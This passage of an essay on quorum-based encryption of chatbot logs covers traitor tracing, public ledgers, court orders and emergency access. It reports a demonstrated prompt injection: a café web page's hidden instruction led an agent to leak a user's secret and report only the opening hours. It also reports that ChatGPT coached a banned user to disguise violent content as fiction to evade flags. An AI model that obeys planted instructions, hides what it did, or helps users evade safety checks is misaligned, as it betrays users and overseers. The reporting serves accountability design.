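Colluders might also sell access to the logs. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that ordinary threshold schemes make this risk-free, because the sellers can build a decoder, a program that decrypts any log but contains nothing that identifies them.

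A quorum of key-holders can even frame their colleagues. In the toy example, key-holders 1, 3 and 4 can reconstruct the polynomial 7 + 3z + 3z² and calculate that key-holders 2 and 5 have the shares 3 and 9. Finding those shares on the black market therefore wouldn't prove who leaked them.

Threshold traitor tracing gives each key-holder distinctive keys, so that a decoder's behaviour reveals whose keys went into it. It works as follows:

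1. Each key-holder gets a different string of bits, such as 00110. Every position in the string has left keys and right keys. A key-holder with a 0 in that position gets a left key, and one with a 1 gets a right key.
2. To encrypt a log key, the server picks a position at random and produces a ciphertext with a left half and a right half. Any three key-holders can open it, whichever sides their keys are on.
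3. If someone hands over a decoder, a tracer tests it on ciphertexts with one or both halves deliberately broken. If the decoder does better with a sound left half than with two broken halves, the tracer writes down 0 for that position. If it doesn't, but repairing the right half changes its answers, the tracer writes down 1. If neither makes a difference, the tracer writes a question mark.
4. The tracer compares the resulting string with everyone's strings. If the sellers had 00110, 10100 and 00100, the second bit can come out only as 0 or a question mark, because none of them has a right key for that position. With enough positions, the comparison identifies at least one seller.

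Boneh and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the tracer will almost always name a real seller and almost never an innocent key-holder. The tracer can run the decoder without seeing its code, but it needs a secret tracing key from the original setup. Someone, such as a buyer who turns whistleblower, also has to hand over the decoder.

The size of the ciphertexts doesn't depend on the number of key-holders. Each key-holder's share is large, because it contains a key for every position, and the number of positions grows slightly faster than the square of the number of key-holders. Tracing is also slow, because at a common security parameter of 128, the tracer would query the decoder about 49,000 times for each position.

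A chatbot provider would face two further problems with the published method. It generates everyone's keys and the tracing key in one place, so it again needs the dealer that distributed key generation removes. It also does not protect against altered ciphertexts. The usual protection is a proof that the ciphertext is valid, but requiring one would probably let a decoder detect the tracer's deliberately invalid ciphertexts and return nothing.

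### Smaller coalitions and newer schemes

Two key-holders in a 3-of-5 group can't build a complete decoder, but they can sell one that needs a partial decryption from a third person. If the decoder works whenever it has enough information, a tracer can clear innocent key-holders one at a time. Suppose key-holders 1 and 4 made it. The decoder fails with only key-holder 1's partial decryption, which adds nothing new, but works when the tracer adds key-holder 2's, so key-holder 2 must be innocent.

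A more cautious seller could make the decoder accept only the exact number of partial decryptions it lacks. Boneh and colleagues proved that, in a large group, a tracer may then need an exponential number of attempts to make the decoder work even once. This hardly matters with five key-holders, because the tracer can try each person's partial decryption separately, and the two that fail belong to the sellers.

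Later research has reduced some of these drawbacks. *Optimal Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme whose keys and ciphertexts barely grow as the group gets larger. *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2025) addresses the reliance on a single authority with a secret tracing key.

Most schemes still identify only one seller. Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026) showed in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* that identifying nearly t sellers with existing techniques requires ciphertexts that grow at least in proportion to t. For a quorum of three, catching one seller may be enough, since that person could name the others.

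The main weakness of tracing for chat logs is that colluders can run an anonymous decryption service instead of selling a decoder, and shut it down when a suspicious ciphertext arrives. Boneh and colleagues think such a service would put off buyers in blockchain trading, because its operators would see the valuable information first and could use it themselves. Someone who wants to read an ex-partner's conversations would probably care much less about that. The colluders can also open a single log and hand over the text, which leaves the tracer with no decoder to test.

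### Making publication a condition of decryption

Another approach is to require a public record before anyone can decrypt. This record can be an append-only log, called a ledger here to avoid confusion with chat logs. People can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones unnoticed. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole ledger. The operator can prove that a ledger of a million entries contains a particular one by supplying only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

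A dishonest operator could still show the key-holders one ledger and the public another. To prevent this, independent witnesses can sign each new fingerprint after checking that it extends the previous one. An opening would then work like this:

1. The provider posts an entry for its request.
2. The ledger returns a proof that it contains the entry, with the witnesses' signatures.
3. Each key-holder's module checks this proof along with the panel's verdict, then computes its partial decryption.
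4. The recipient posts a receipt.

The entry should hide the details of the case. The provider can do this with a cryptographic commitment, publishing a hash of the request combined with a long random number. Nobody can work out the request from the hash, but the provider can later reveal the request and the number to prove that it hasn't changed the request. Without the random number, anyone could test guesses about who was under suspicion by hashing them and comparing the results.

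Like the flag certificates, this check can't stop three key-holders who have extracted their shares from the modules, because threshold ElGamal decryption works without the ledger.

Green and colleagues designed systems in which it does. For messages sent after a warrant takes effect, their construction works as follows:

1. The police obtain a signed warrant from a judge. They post an encrypted version on a public ledger with whatever information the rules require them to disclose, and a proof that the warrant complies with the rules.
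2. Before sending a message, the user's app fetches this entry and checks the proof.
3. The app encrypts the message once for the intended recipient and once for the police. The police can open their version only if the warrant covers the message.
4. The app proves that both versions contain the same message, without revealing it.

The ledger holds no decryption key, so breaking into it does not let a thief read messages. Even if the police and the judge are both corrupt, they cannot activate a warrant without leaving a public trace. Green and colleagues proved mathematically that the system is secure in this way, but they did not build or time it, and they describe the general technique it uses as very inefficient.

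Their version for messages sent before a warrant needs witness encryption, which is still impractical. They don't propose either system for deployment. They note that experts disagree about whether traditional safeguards, including threshold cryptography, are enough to make such access safe.

### Checking sealed court orders without opening them

In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Frankle, Park and colleagues built a more practical system for a similar problem. American judges often seal orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data, so that suspects don't find out. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, observed that courts forget about many of these orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. Deliberate abuse is also a problem. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on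 a love interest.

In the proposed system, the judge posts a commitment to each order and the date its seal expires. The investigators post a commitment to their request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order. The proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the public can check that both documents contain the same email address without learning the address. The company posts a similar proof about the data it hands over.

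A chatbot panel could take the judge's role. The panel would commit to the fingerprint of the log it approved, and the key-holders would prove that they had opened only that log. If linking the decryption to a specific approval revealed too much, the key-holders could prove only that the log matched one of the last 1,000 approvals.

Frankle and colleagues found that each such proof was 287 bytes long, not counting the commitments it referred to, and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create. Checking a proof took a few milliseconds when it referred to a single earlier commitment, and up to 338 milliseconds when it hid the match among 1,000 commitments. At two minutes per proof, creating proofs for the 94 openings per million conversations in the earlier example would take about three hours of computing.

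An agency and a company that collude can post nothing to the ledger. Frankle and colleagues rely on the courts to catch this when prosecutors present the data as evidence. A chatbot provider could require a ledger entry before anyone bans an account or contacts the police on the basis of an opened conversation. Colluders who read the text out of curiosity, or pass it to someone who never uses it openly, would still go undetected.

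### CORDE's record of each disclosure

CORDE, the disclosure-recording system that Shiina and colleagues presented in November 2026, relies on the risk of being caught to deter the provider. Its threat model assumes that the provider controls the machines, network and storage, and may try to delete records or replace the ledger with an older copy if users wouldn't notice. Users have to trust the enclave hardware and whoever reviewed the code. The model excludes side channels and anything a recipient does with the data.

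CORDE runs the chatbot in one enclave and the ledger in another:

1. Software in the chatbot's enclave labels everything derived from a user's data with that user's identity, including summaries and search queries.
2. Before any of this leaves for the provider or a third party, the software sends the ledger a record of the exact contents, the recipient and the reason.
3. The ledger stores the record, gives it the next number in that user's sequence and confirms that it has done so.
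4. Only then does the software release the data, and only to the recipient in the record.
5. When the user asks for their records, the ledger signs the latest number in the sequence. If it is 12, the user's software checks that records 1 to 12 are all there and unaltered.

A provider might try to run two genuine ledgers, record disclosures in one and show users the other. CORDE prevents this by giving each ledger its own key pair. Before sending anything, the user's software checks which ledger the chatbot's enclave is using, and it later accepts only records signed by that ledger.

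The 0.44% delay mentioned earlier is relative to the same AI agent running in an enclave without these records. The researchers gave each version 723 tasks that used outside services, and the average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 without it. Each record took about 43 milliseconds, for a total of 0.8 seconds per task. The outside services received 13,402 requests, and every request matched a record, including its contents.

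The researchers also deliberately made the ledger fail, and the corresponding data stayed inside the enclave. These tests are good evidence that the software works as intended, but not a formal proof. A shared ledger handled about 880 records a second, far more than a quorum would need to record the conversations it opens.

A demonstration with invented data shows what a user can learn from the record. The user told the agent a secret and asked it not to share it, then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent obeyed and told the user only the opening hours, but the record contained the secret and showed where the agent had sent it.

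The provider then had another AI agent investigate inside the enclave. The agent identified the hidden instruction as the cause without revealing the secret to the provider. A chatbot provider could probably handle some flagged conversations this way, without anyone reading them.

CORDE does not check whether a disclosure was justified. In the demonstration, the recorded reason for sending the secret was "execute the model-selected external tool", which was accurate but did not justify sending it. The system could also record "safety review" as the reason a provider took an entire conversation. Someone has to read the records and object to unjustified disclosures, and most users probably won't.

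### Combining CORDE with a quorum

CORDE could make secret decryption much harder in a quorum system. In the earlier design, where the enclave holds half of each log key, colluding key-holders can't open a log by themselves. The enclave could combine its half with theirs internally and release the text only after recording the disclosure. Three colluding key-holders would then have to leave a record or break the enclave.

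This is probably the best available protection against silent collusion, but it depends heavily on hardware. If the colluders extract the enclave's half of the key, they can again decrypt without leaving a trace.

The ledger must also survive failures. CORDE keeps copies of its latest state on several machines, but if too many crash together, users may permanently lose access to their records. Users also can't always tell whether such a loss was an accident or the provider destroying evidence. Keeping copies with independent organisations would help, provided the records are encrypted.

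### When to tell the user

CORDE lets users see a disclosure as soon as the ledger has recorded it. That is ideal for someone whose data went to a search engine, but it could ruin an investigation. A suspect who learns that the panel has opened their conversation may destroy evidence, warn accomplices or act sooner.

When the panel approves an opening, it could set a notification date that depends on what happens next. The periods in the table are only a starting point.

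| What happens after the opening | When to notify the user | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer finds no misuse | Within a week | There is no investigation to protect |
| The provider bans the account | At the same time | The user will notice anyway and may want to appeal |
| The provider investigates linked accounts | After 30 days, renewable | Other members of the group may still be active |
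| The provider refers the case to the police | After 90 days, renewable | The police may need time to find evidence or people in danger |

Notifying people after a dismissal carries some risk. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 5% of the 85 harmful conversations in the earlier example, about four attackers would learn that someone had read their conversation. Nine innocent people would get the same notice. The risk seems acceptable for most kinds of misuse, but a panel might wait longer before sending notices in the most dangerous categories.

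Notifying users of every flag would be harder to justify, because attackers could use the notices to learn what gets past the classifier. The notices would also worry roughly 1,000 innocent people per million conversations. But if five reviewers have read a summary or an extract, other people have already learned part of what the conversation said. The provider should probably notify users about extracts as well as full openings, and explain in its terms how it uses summaries.

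Secrecy should end automatically unless panel members vote again to extend it and give a reason. Putting each notification date on the public ledger, without the user's name, would let outsiders count overdue notices. This would guard against the problem Judge Smith found, where secrecy lasted because nobody remembered to end it.

Delaying notice to users is difficult with CORDE's numbered records, because a missing number would alert the suspect. One solution is to give every account a locked entry each week, whether or not anyone has opened one of its conversations. The entries would all look the same and become readable a year later, so no investigation could stay secret for more than a year after its entry. Users could receive separate notices earlier. The key-holders could enforce the one-year limit by locking each month's entries with a new key and publishing that key on schedule. Also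 encrypting the entries with the user's own key would stop everyone else from reading them.

### Publishing statistics without exposing cases

Published statistics can show whether the system is being used as promised even while individual cases are secret. Besides the flag counts and refusal rates suggested earlier, the provider could publish how many openings in each category led to a ban, a police referral or no action, and how many notices were overdue and appeals successful. If the panel approved 99% of requests and reviewers later dismissed half of those cases, users would have good reason to distrust it.

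Small counts can identify people. If a report lists one opening for biological weapons in March, someone who asked about a virus that month may guess that the opened conversation was theirs. The provider could combine rare categories or replace any count below ten with "fewer than ten". It must also keep readers from recovering hidden counts by subtraction. If the total is 94 and the visible categories add up to 93, the hidden category contains one case.

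Frankle and colleagues warn that frequent reports can reveal too much when readers combine them with the timing of particular cases. Quarterly figures would usually be safer than weekly ones, and the provider could post ledger entries in daily batches to hide exactly when each request arrived.

The public might want to know how many reviewers approve more than 95% of requests, but publishing each reviewer's record could expose them to pressure. Secure multiparty computation lets a group calculate a joint result from private data without revealing anyone's individual figures. Frankle and colleagues tested it for American courts, with each simulated judge splitting their figures into shares for 12 appeal courts. The appeal courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds when adding up figures from 1,000 judges. Counting how many judges exceeded a limit took tens of minutes in large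 tests, which is acceptable for a quarterly report.

The key-holders' modules could also publish signed counts of their partial decryptions. If each of 94 openings needs exactly three, the modules should report 282 in total. A total of 300 would mean 18 unexplained partial decryptions, enough to open six more logs. Failed requests and test cases would need their own entries on the ledger so that the totals matched. The counts would not include decryptions made with copied shares.

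## Court orders, mandatory reports and emergencies

A provider without the key can hand over only an encrypted log. But a court can order the key-holders to decrypt it, or order the provider to keep readable copies of future conversations.

### What a court can order

In American civil cases, each side must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Some courts count documents as under a company's control if it could in practice obtain them by asking. If the key-holders' contracts oblige them to carry out the provider's requests, a judge could decide that the provider controls the readable text and penalise it for not producing it. The argument for control is weaker if the key-holders can refuse requests and sometimes do.

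A court can also order the key-holders to decrypt a conversation. In the United States, they could object that a request is too broad, but would probably have to obey a narrow one. Suspects there sometimes refuse to unlock a device by invoking their right not to incriminate themselves, but key-holders are not suspects, and organisations do not have that right. Under Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, the authorities can demand either the decrypted text or the key. Refusing can lead to up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

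A demand for key shares is far more dangerous than a demand for one log, because three shares open every log from the same period, while three partial decryptions open only one. Key-holders should offer partial decryptions and contest any demand for a share. This is easier if each share is held in a hardware module that cannot export it.

Orders about future conversations are harder to resist. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, to hand over the key that protected all its customers' connections, because investigators wanted one customer's data. The owner shut the service down. A court might order a chatbot provider to save a readable copy of each conversation before encrypting it. If the software ran in an attested enclave, this change would give it a new measurement, so the provider could not easily make the change in secret. The provider could still make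 the change openly, or withdraw the protection from one country, as Apple did in February 2025 when it stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new British users after a government demand for access.

### The New York Times' demand for ChatGPT logs

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles, and other publishers later joined the litigation. They wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence of how the chatbot used their work. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs, including chats that users had deleted. She saw a risk that evidence would otherwise disappear, The Decoder reported, but some companies thought keeping their confidential data longer might breach their contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended that September.

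The publishers also wanted to read the logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, but The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) put the original request at 120 million and OpenAI's offer at 20 million. The eventual sample was 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

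OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs, arguing that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. Its formal objection, *Memorandum of Law* (2025), also cited research on how anonymisation can fail. Wang insisted on the whole sample, with personal details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders and rejected the privacy objection, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. Berg's *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* (2026) dated the ruling to 5 January. OpenAI complied, under controls meant to stop the newspaper copying irrelevant data.

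Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported in March that Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle some or all of the case without a trial.

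If a 3-of-5 quorum had protected these conversations, the preservation order would have had to cover the key as well as the files. Otherwise, OpenAI could have kept every encrypted log and still lost the evidence when the key-holders destroyed their old shares on schedule. At least three key-holders would have had to keep their shares, and if each key covered a month of logs, every log from that month would have stayed readable.

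For a small number of logs, the key-holders could avoid this by creating a second, longer-lasting group key. They would encrypt their partial decryptions of each log with the second public key, just as they would for a single recipient. Combining the results gives the log's mask, still encrypted under the second key. The old key can then expire on time without anyone reading the conversation.

Decrypting the 20 million conversations would have taken each participating key-holder less than six hours of computing, at one millisecond per partial decryption. But a five-member panel that spent three minutes per person on each summary would have needed five million hours of work. A court that had already ruled on relevance would have had little reason to wait for the panel, and could have ordered the key-holders to skip it and raise any limit on openings. The quorum would have given the key-holders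 a chance to object in court, but it probably would not have changed the result.

Deletion would have protected users better, because a court cannot obtain logs that the provider no longer has. However, a court can order the provider to stop deleting new logs.

### Key-holders in several countries

If the five key-holders are in five different countries, no single government can easily compel three of them. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, but a foreign university that holds a key share may have no business or property in the US that a US court could threaten.

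The usual route is a treaty request from one government to another. In 2013 a White House review group found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. By then, a log that expires after 30 days would have been deleted unless someone had arranged to preserve it.

Key-holders can also face contradictory laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not allow a foreign court's order alone to justify sending personal data abroad unless an international agreement supports it, although other legal grounds may apply. Swiss criminal law forbids carrying out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. A Swiss key-holder who obeys an American order might therefore break the law at home. Refusing might lead to penalties in the United States, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that such foreign laws do not automatically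 excuse anyone from producing evidence.

The provider should pay for the key-holders' legal defence in advance and agree with them which courts' orders they will follow. It should also avoid choosing three countries whose police and intelligence services routinely work together. However, spreading key-holders widely across countries delays justified orders too. A court investigating a murder could find that two key-holders are willing to help but three need permission from their own governments.

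### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but does not require them to look for it. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies, and that courts have upheld the reporting law because companies remain free not to search. If a government required chatbot scanning or gave the police a key share, a court might treat the scan or the opening of a conversation as a government search.

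OpenAI keeps suspected abuse images for manual review even under zero data retention because of the reporting duty. In the first half of 2025, it made 75,027 reports to NCMEC, or about 415 a day. That count includes follow-ups and some repeated reports of the same content.

If each report needed three partial decryptions, each of five key-holders would average about 250 a day. More seriously, several extra people might have to look at the reported images. Possessing these images is a crime, the legal protections for providers may not cover outside panel members, and US law requires providers to minimise the number of employees with access to them.

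A provider should therefore probably send these images to a small trained team without a quorum vote. Removing human review altogether could slow an investigation. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that police had needed a warrant to open files that Google had reported automatically, because no Google employee had looked at them.

This exception gives the provider a way around the quorum, so it has to be narrow. The enclave could release the flagged image without the surrounding conversation and record each release on the public ledger. A sudden increase in releases could reveal that the provider had widened the category.

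Requiring a company to report what it finds may also discourage it from looking, as de Mello Barreto warns. A provider could adopt a quorum partly to avoid knowing what its users do. Regulators should therefore check that the provider still scans conversations and asks the panel to open suspicious ones.

### European data protection duties

An encrypted log is still personal data under the GDPR if the provider can have it decrypted. The provider therefore needs a legal basis for keeping the log, must not keep it longer than necessary and must protect it. A quorum helps mainly with protection. Conversations about health, religion or politics need stronger justification, and a chatbot provider cannot know in advance which ones will touch on these subjects.

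Users can also demand a copy of their data, which the provider must normally supply within a month. If only the quorum could decrypt the logs, the key-holders would have to take part in every such request. The separately encrypted chat history suggested earlier would avoid this.

Key-holders who help decide which conversations to open would probably share legal responsibility with the provider. Sending the text to a panel member outside the EU would have to comply with the rules on international data transfers. If three key-holders colluded, the provider would usually have to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, but the provider might never find out if they kept it secret.

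These duties can clash with American litigation. OpenAI argued that the 2025 preservation order conflicted with the GDPR (Gülen, 2025, *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*). A quorum would not resolve that conflict, since keeping even an encrypted log for longer than necessary can violate the GDPR.

A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. If it does, a provider would need to know when a flag on a conversation it cannot read becomes a suspicion it must report.

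### The Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) lists the victims as her mother, her 11-year-old brother, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered both a ban and a police referral. They did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. Vennavally-Rao, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that some safety staff had wanted to alert the police. OpenAI contacted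 the police after the attack.

After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. Mark Follman of *Mother Jones* later reviewed large parts of both accounts. He reported that ChatGPT had explained the ban to her and suggested presenting violent content as fictional or hypothetical to avoid another flag. OpenAI has not answered his question about whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

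O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if the company discovered it today. Under the new criteria, a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to make a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police.

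Solomon also wanted OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Solomon said the company had agreed to apply its new standards to old cases, but OpenAI did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the bill would require a regulated chatbot to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a person available (Sookman, 2026, *Canada’s Bill C-34*). Software could do this during the scan, without anyone opening the log.

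Canada's Bill C-34 focuses on disclosing safety policies and does not add a duty to report incidents, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* says providers would have to describe any procedure they have for alerting the police and publish how often they use it. The law professor Michael Geist had argued for this kind of transparency in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). The new regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms*. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the bill was still before a parliamentary committee in early December, and that the minister responsible had cited Tumbler Ridge there in its defence.

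British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating. The commissioner's office ordered OpenAI to produce information about the attacker's interactions with ChatGPT, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

### How a quorum might have changed the decision

More than seven months passed between the ban and the attack, so a panel that took a few days to open the conversation would have made little difference to the timing. OpenAI's reviewers had already read the flagged material and decided against a referral. They could have applied the same criteria and reached the same decision if a quorum had approved the opening, and they would have had less information if it had refused.

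The provider could also let the panel vote on police referrals, but requiring a majority could make a referral less likely than leaving the decision to a single reviewer. Suppose the signs are ambiguous and each of five members independently has a 40% chance of wanting to call the police. At least three would agree only 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single reviewer. If two votes were enough, the chance would rise to 66%.

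The lower threshold would also send the police to more harmless people. If each member wanted to refer 2% of harmless users, a two-vote rule would refer about one in 260 of them, compared with one in 13,000 under a majority rule. Nobody knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, because that also depended on what the police could legally have done and what they would have found.

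A quorum could have made the later investigation harder. OpenAI gave the second account to the police on discovering it. If no classifier had flagged that account, a system restricted to flagged logs could not have opened it, even for a murder investigation. If the logs and keys still existed, Solomon's request would have needed a new vote on each flagged case. But with the independent custodian suggested earlier, key-holders could open flagged logs for an investigator without OpenAI's cooperation.

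### Emergency access with fewer approvals

Some threats leave only hours to act. Suppose a flag arrives at night, each of five key-holders has a 50% chance of answering within an hour, and each has the usual 5% chance of being corrupt.

| Approvals required | Chance that enough key-holders answer within an hour | Chance that enough are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 81% | 2.3% |
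| 3 of 5 | 50% | 0.12% |

Letting any two of the five key-holders open a log in an emergency would make collusion about 20 times as likely as under the 3-of-5 rule. The server would have to encrypt each log key a second time, with a group key that any two key-holders can use. The encryption would then no longer enforce the 3-of-5 rule, because two colluders could open any log at any time, whether or not there was an emergency.

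Outsiders exploit emergency procedures too. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who posed as police officers and sent forged emergency requests. Such requests succeed because recipients fear that someone will die while they check.

The provider could reduce the damage by using the emergency key only for logs that the classifier marks as an immediate threat to life. If these were 1% of the 1,090 flagged logs in the earlier example, two colluders could open only about 11 conversations per million. But the classifier's rules would then matter even more, since broadening the definition of an emergency would weaken the protection of many more logs.

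A better solution is to keep the threshold at three and pay organisations to have someone on duty day and night. If each key-holder has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, the chance of reaching three is 99%. This costs more than lowering the threshold but does not make collusion easier.

The provider could also call the police before anyone opens the log. US law permits companies to disclose communications if they reasonably believe someone faces immediate danger of death or serious injury, though de Mello Barreto notes that AI providers have no clear obligation to do so. A flag alone would rarely justify that belief, since only about 8% of flags were correct in the earlier example. The on-duty key-holders could release a short summary, which would give the provider more evidence without exposing the whole conversation.

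### The key-escrow objection

Key escrow means giving a third party a copy of all or part of a decryption key so that the authorities can use it later. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators listen with legal authorisation. The plan split each chip's key between two escrow agents, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a part of the Treasury Department, so that neither agent could use its half alone.

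The Clipper chip's key escrow was a 2-of-2 quorum, but both escrow agents belonged to the executive branch of the same government. The agents would also give their halves of a chip's key to investigators, who could then rebuild the key and decrypt any call they had recorded from that chip. A chatbot quorum would avoid both problems if its key-holders were independent and released partial decryptions instead of their shares of the key.

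Clipper also had a technical flaw. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data that investigators needed to identify the right key. The chip checked this data with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random data until the chip accepted some. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government eventually dropped the plan.

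*Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by 15 security experts, responded to governments' renewed calls for access to encrypted messages. It argued that such access would add complexity, and therefore new vulnerabilities, and create valuable targets for attackers. It would also undermine forward secrecy, the practice of discarding keys after use so that someone who steals a key later cannot read old messages. The experts saw no good answer to which governments should get access. They also doubted that splitting the key would solve the problem, because the police wanted quick access and several key-holders would slow them down. A chatbot quorum would face the same pressure for speed under the emergency route described above.

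The main reply is that most chatbot providers can already read their users' logs, so the valuable target already exists and a quorum would narrow access to it. The objection about complexity still applies, since key generation, hardware modules and enclaves can all have flaws. But the system would have to fail badly to be less private than logs the provider can open alone.

This reply is weaker if the provider would otherwise have deleted the logs. A company that adopted a quorum to justify keeping every conversation for two years could leave its users worse off than one that deleted conversations after 30 days. Governments might also cite a working chatbot quorum as evidence that encrypted messaging services could safely add one. The wider dispute continues in Canada, where Signal may withdraw its messaging app over another proposed law, Bill C-22, according to the title of a November 2026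 podcast episode by Geist.

The key-escrow objection applies in full to assistants that already keep conversations private from the provider. Some run entirely on the user's device, and others run in an enclave and keep no readable log, as Apple's Private Cloud Compute is designed to do. Adding a quorum would give outsiders a way to read conversations that only the user can read now, and a court could order them to use it. Without a quorum, the provider can still block dangerous requests with filters on the device or inside the enclave, though investigators would not have the evidence that a stored log could provide.
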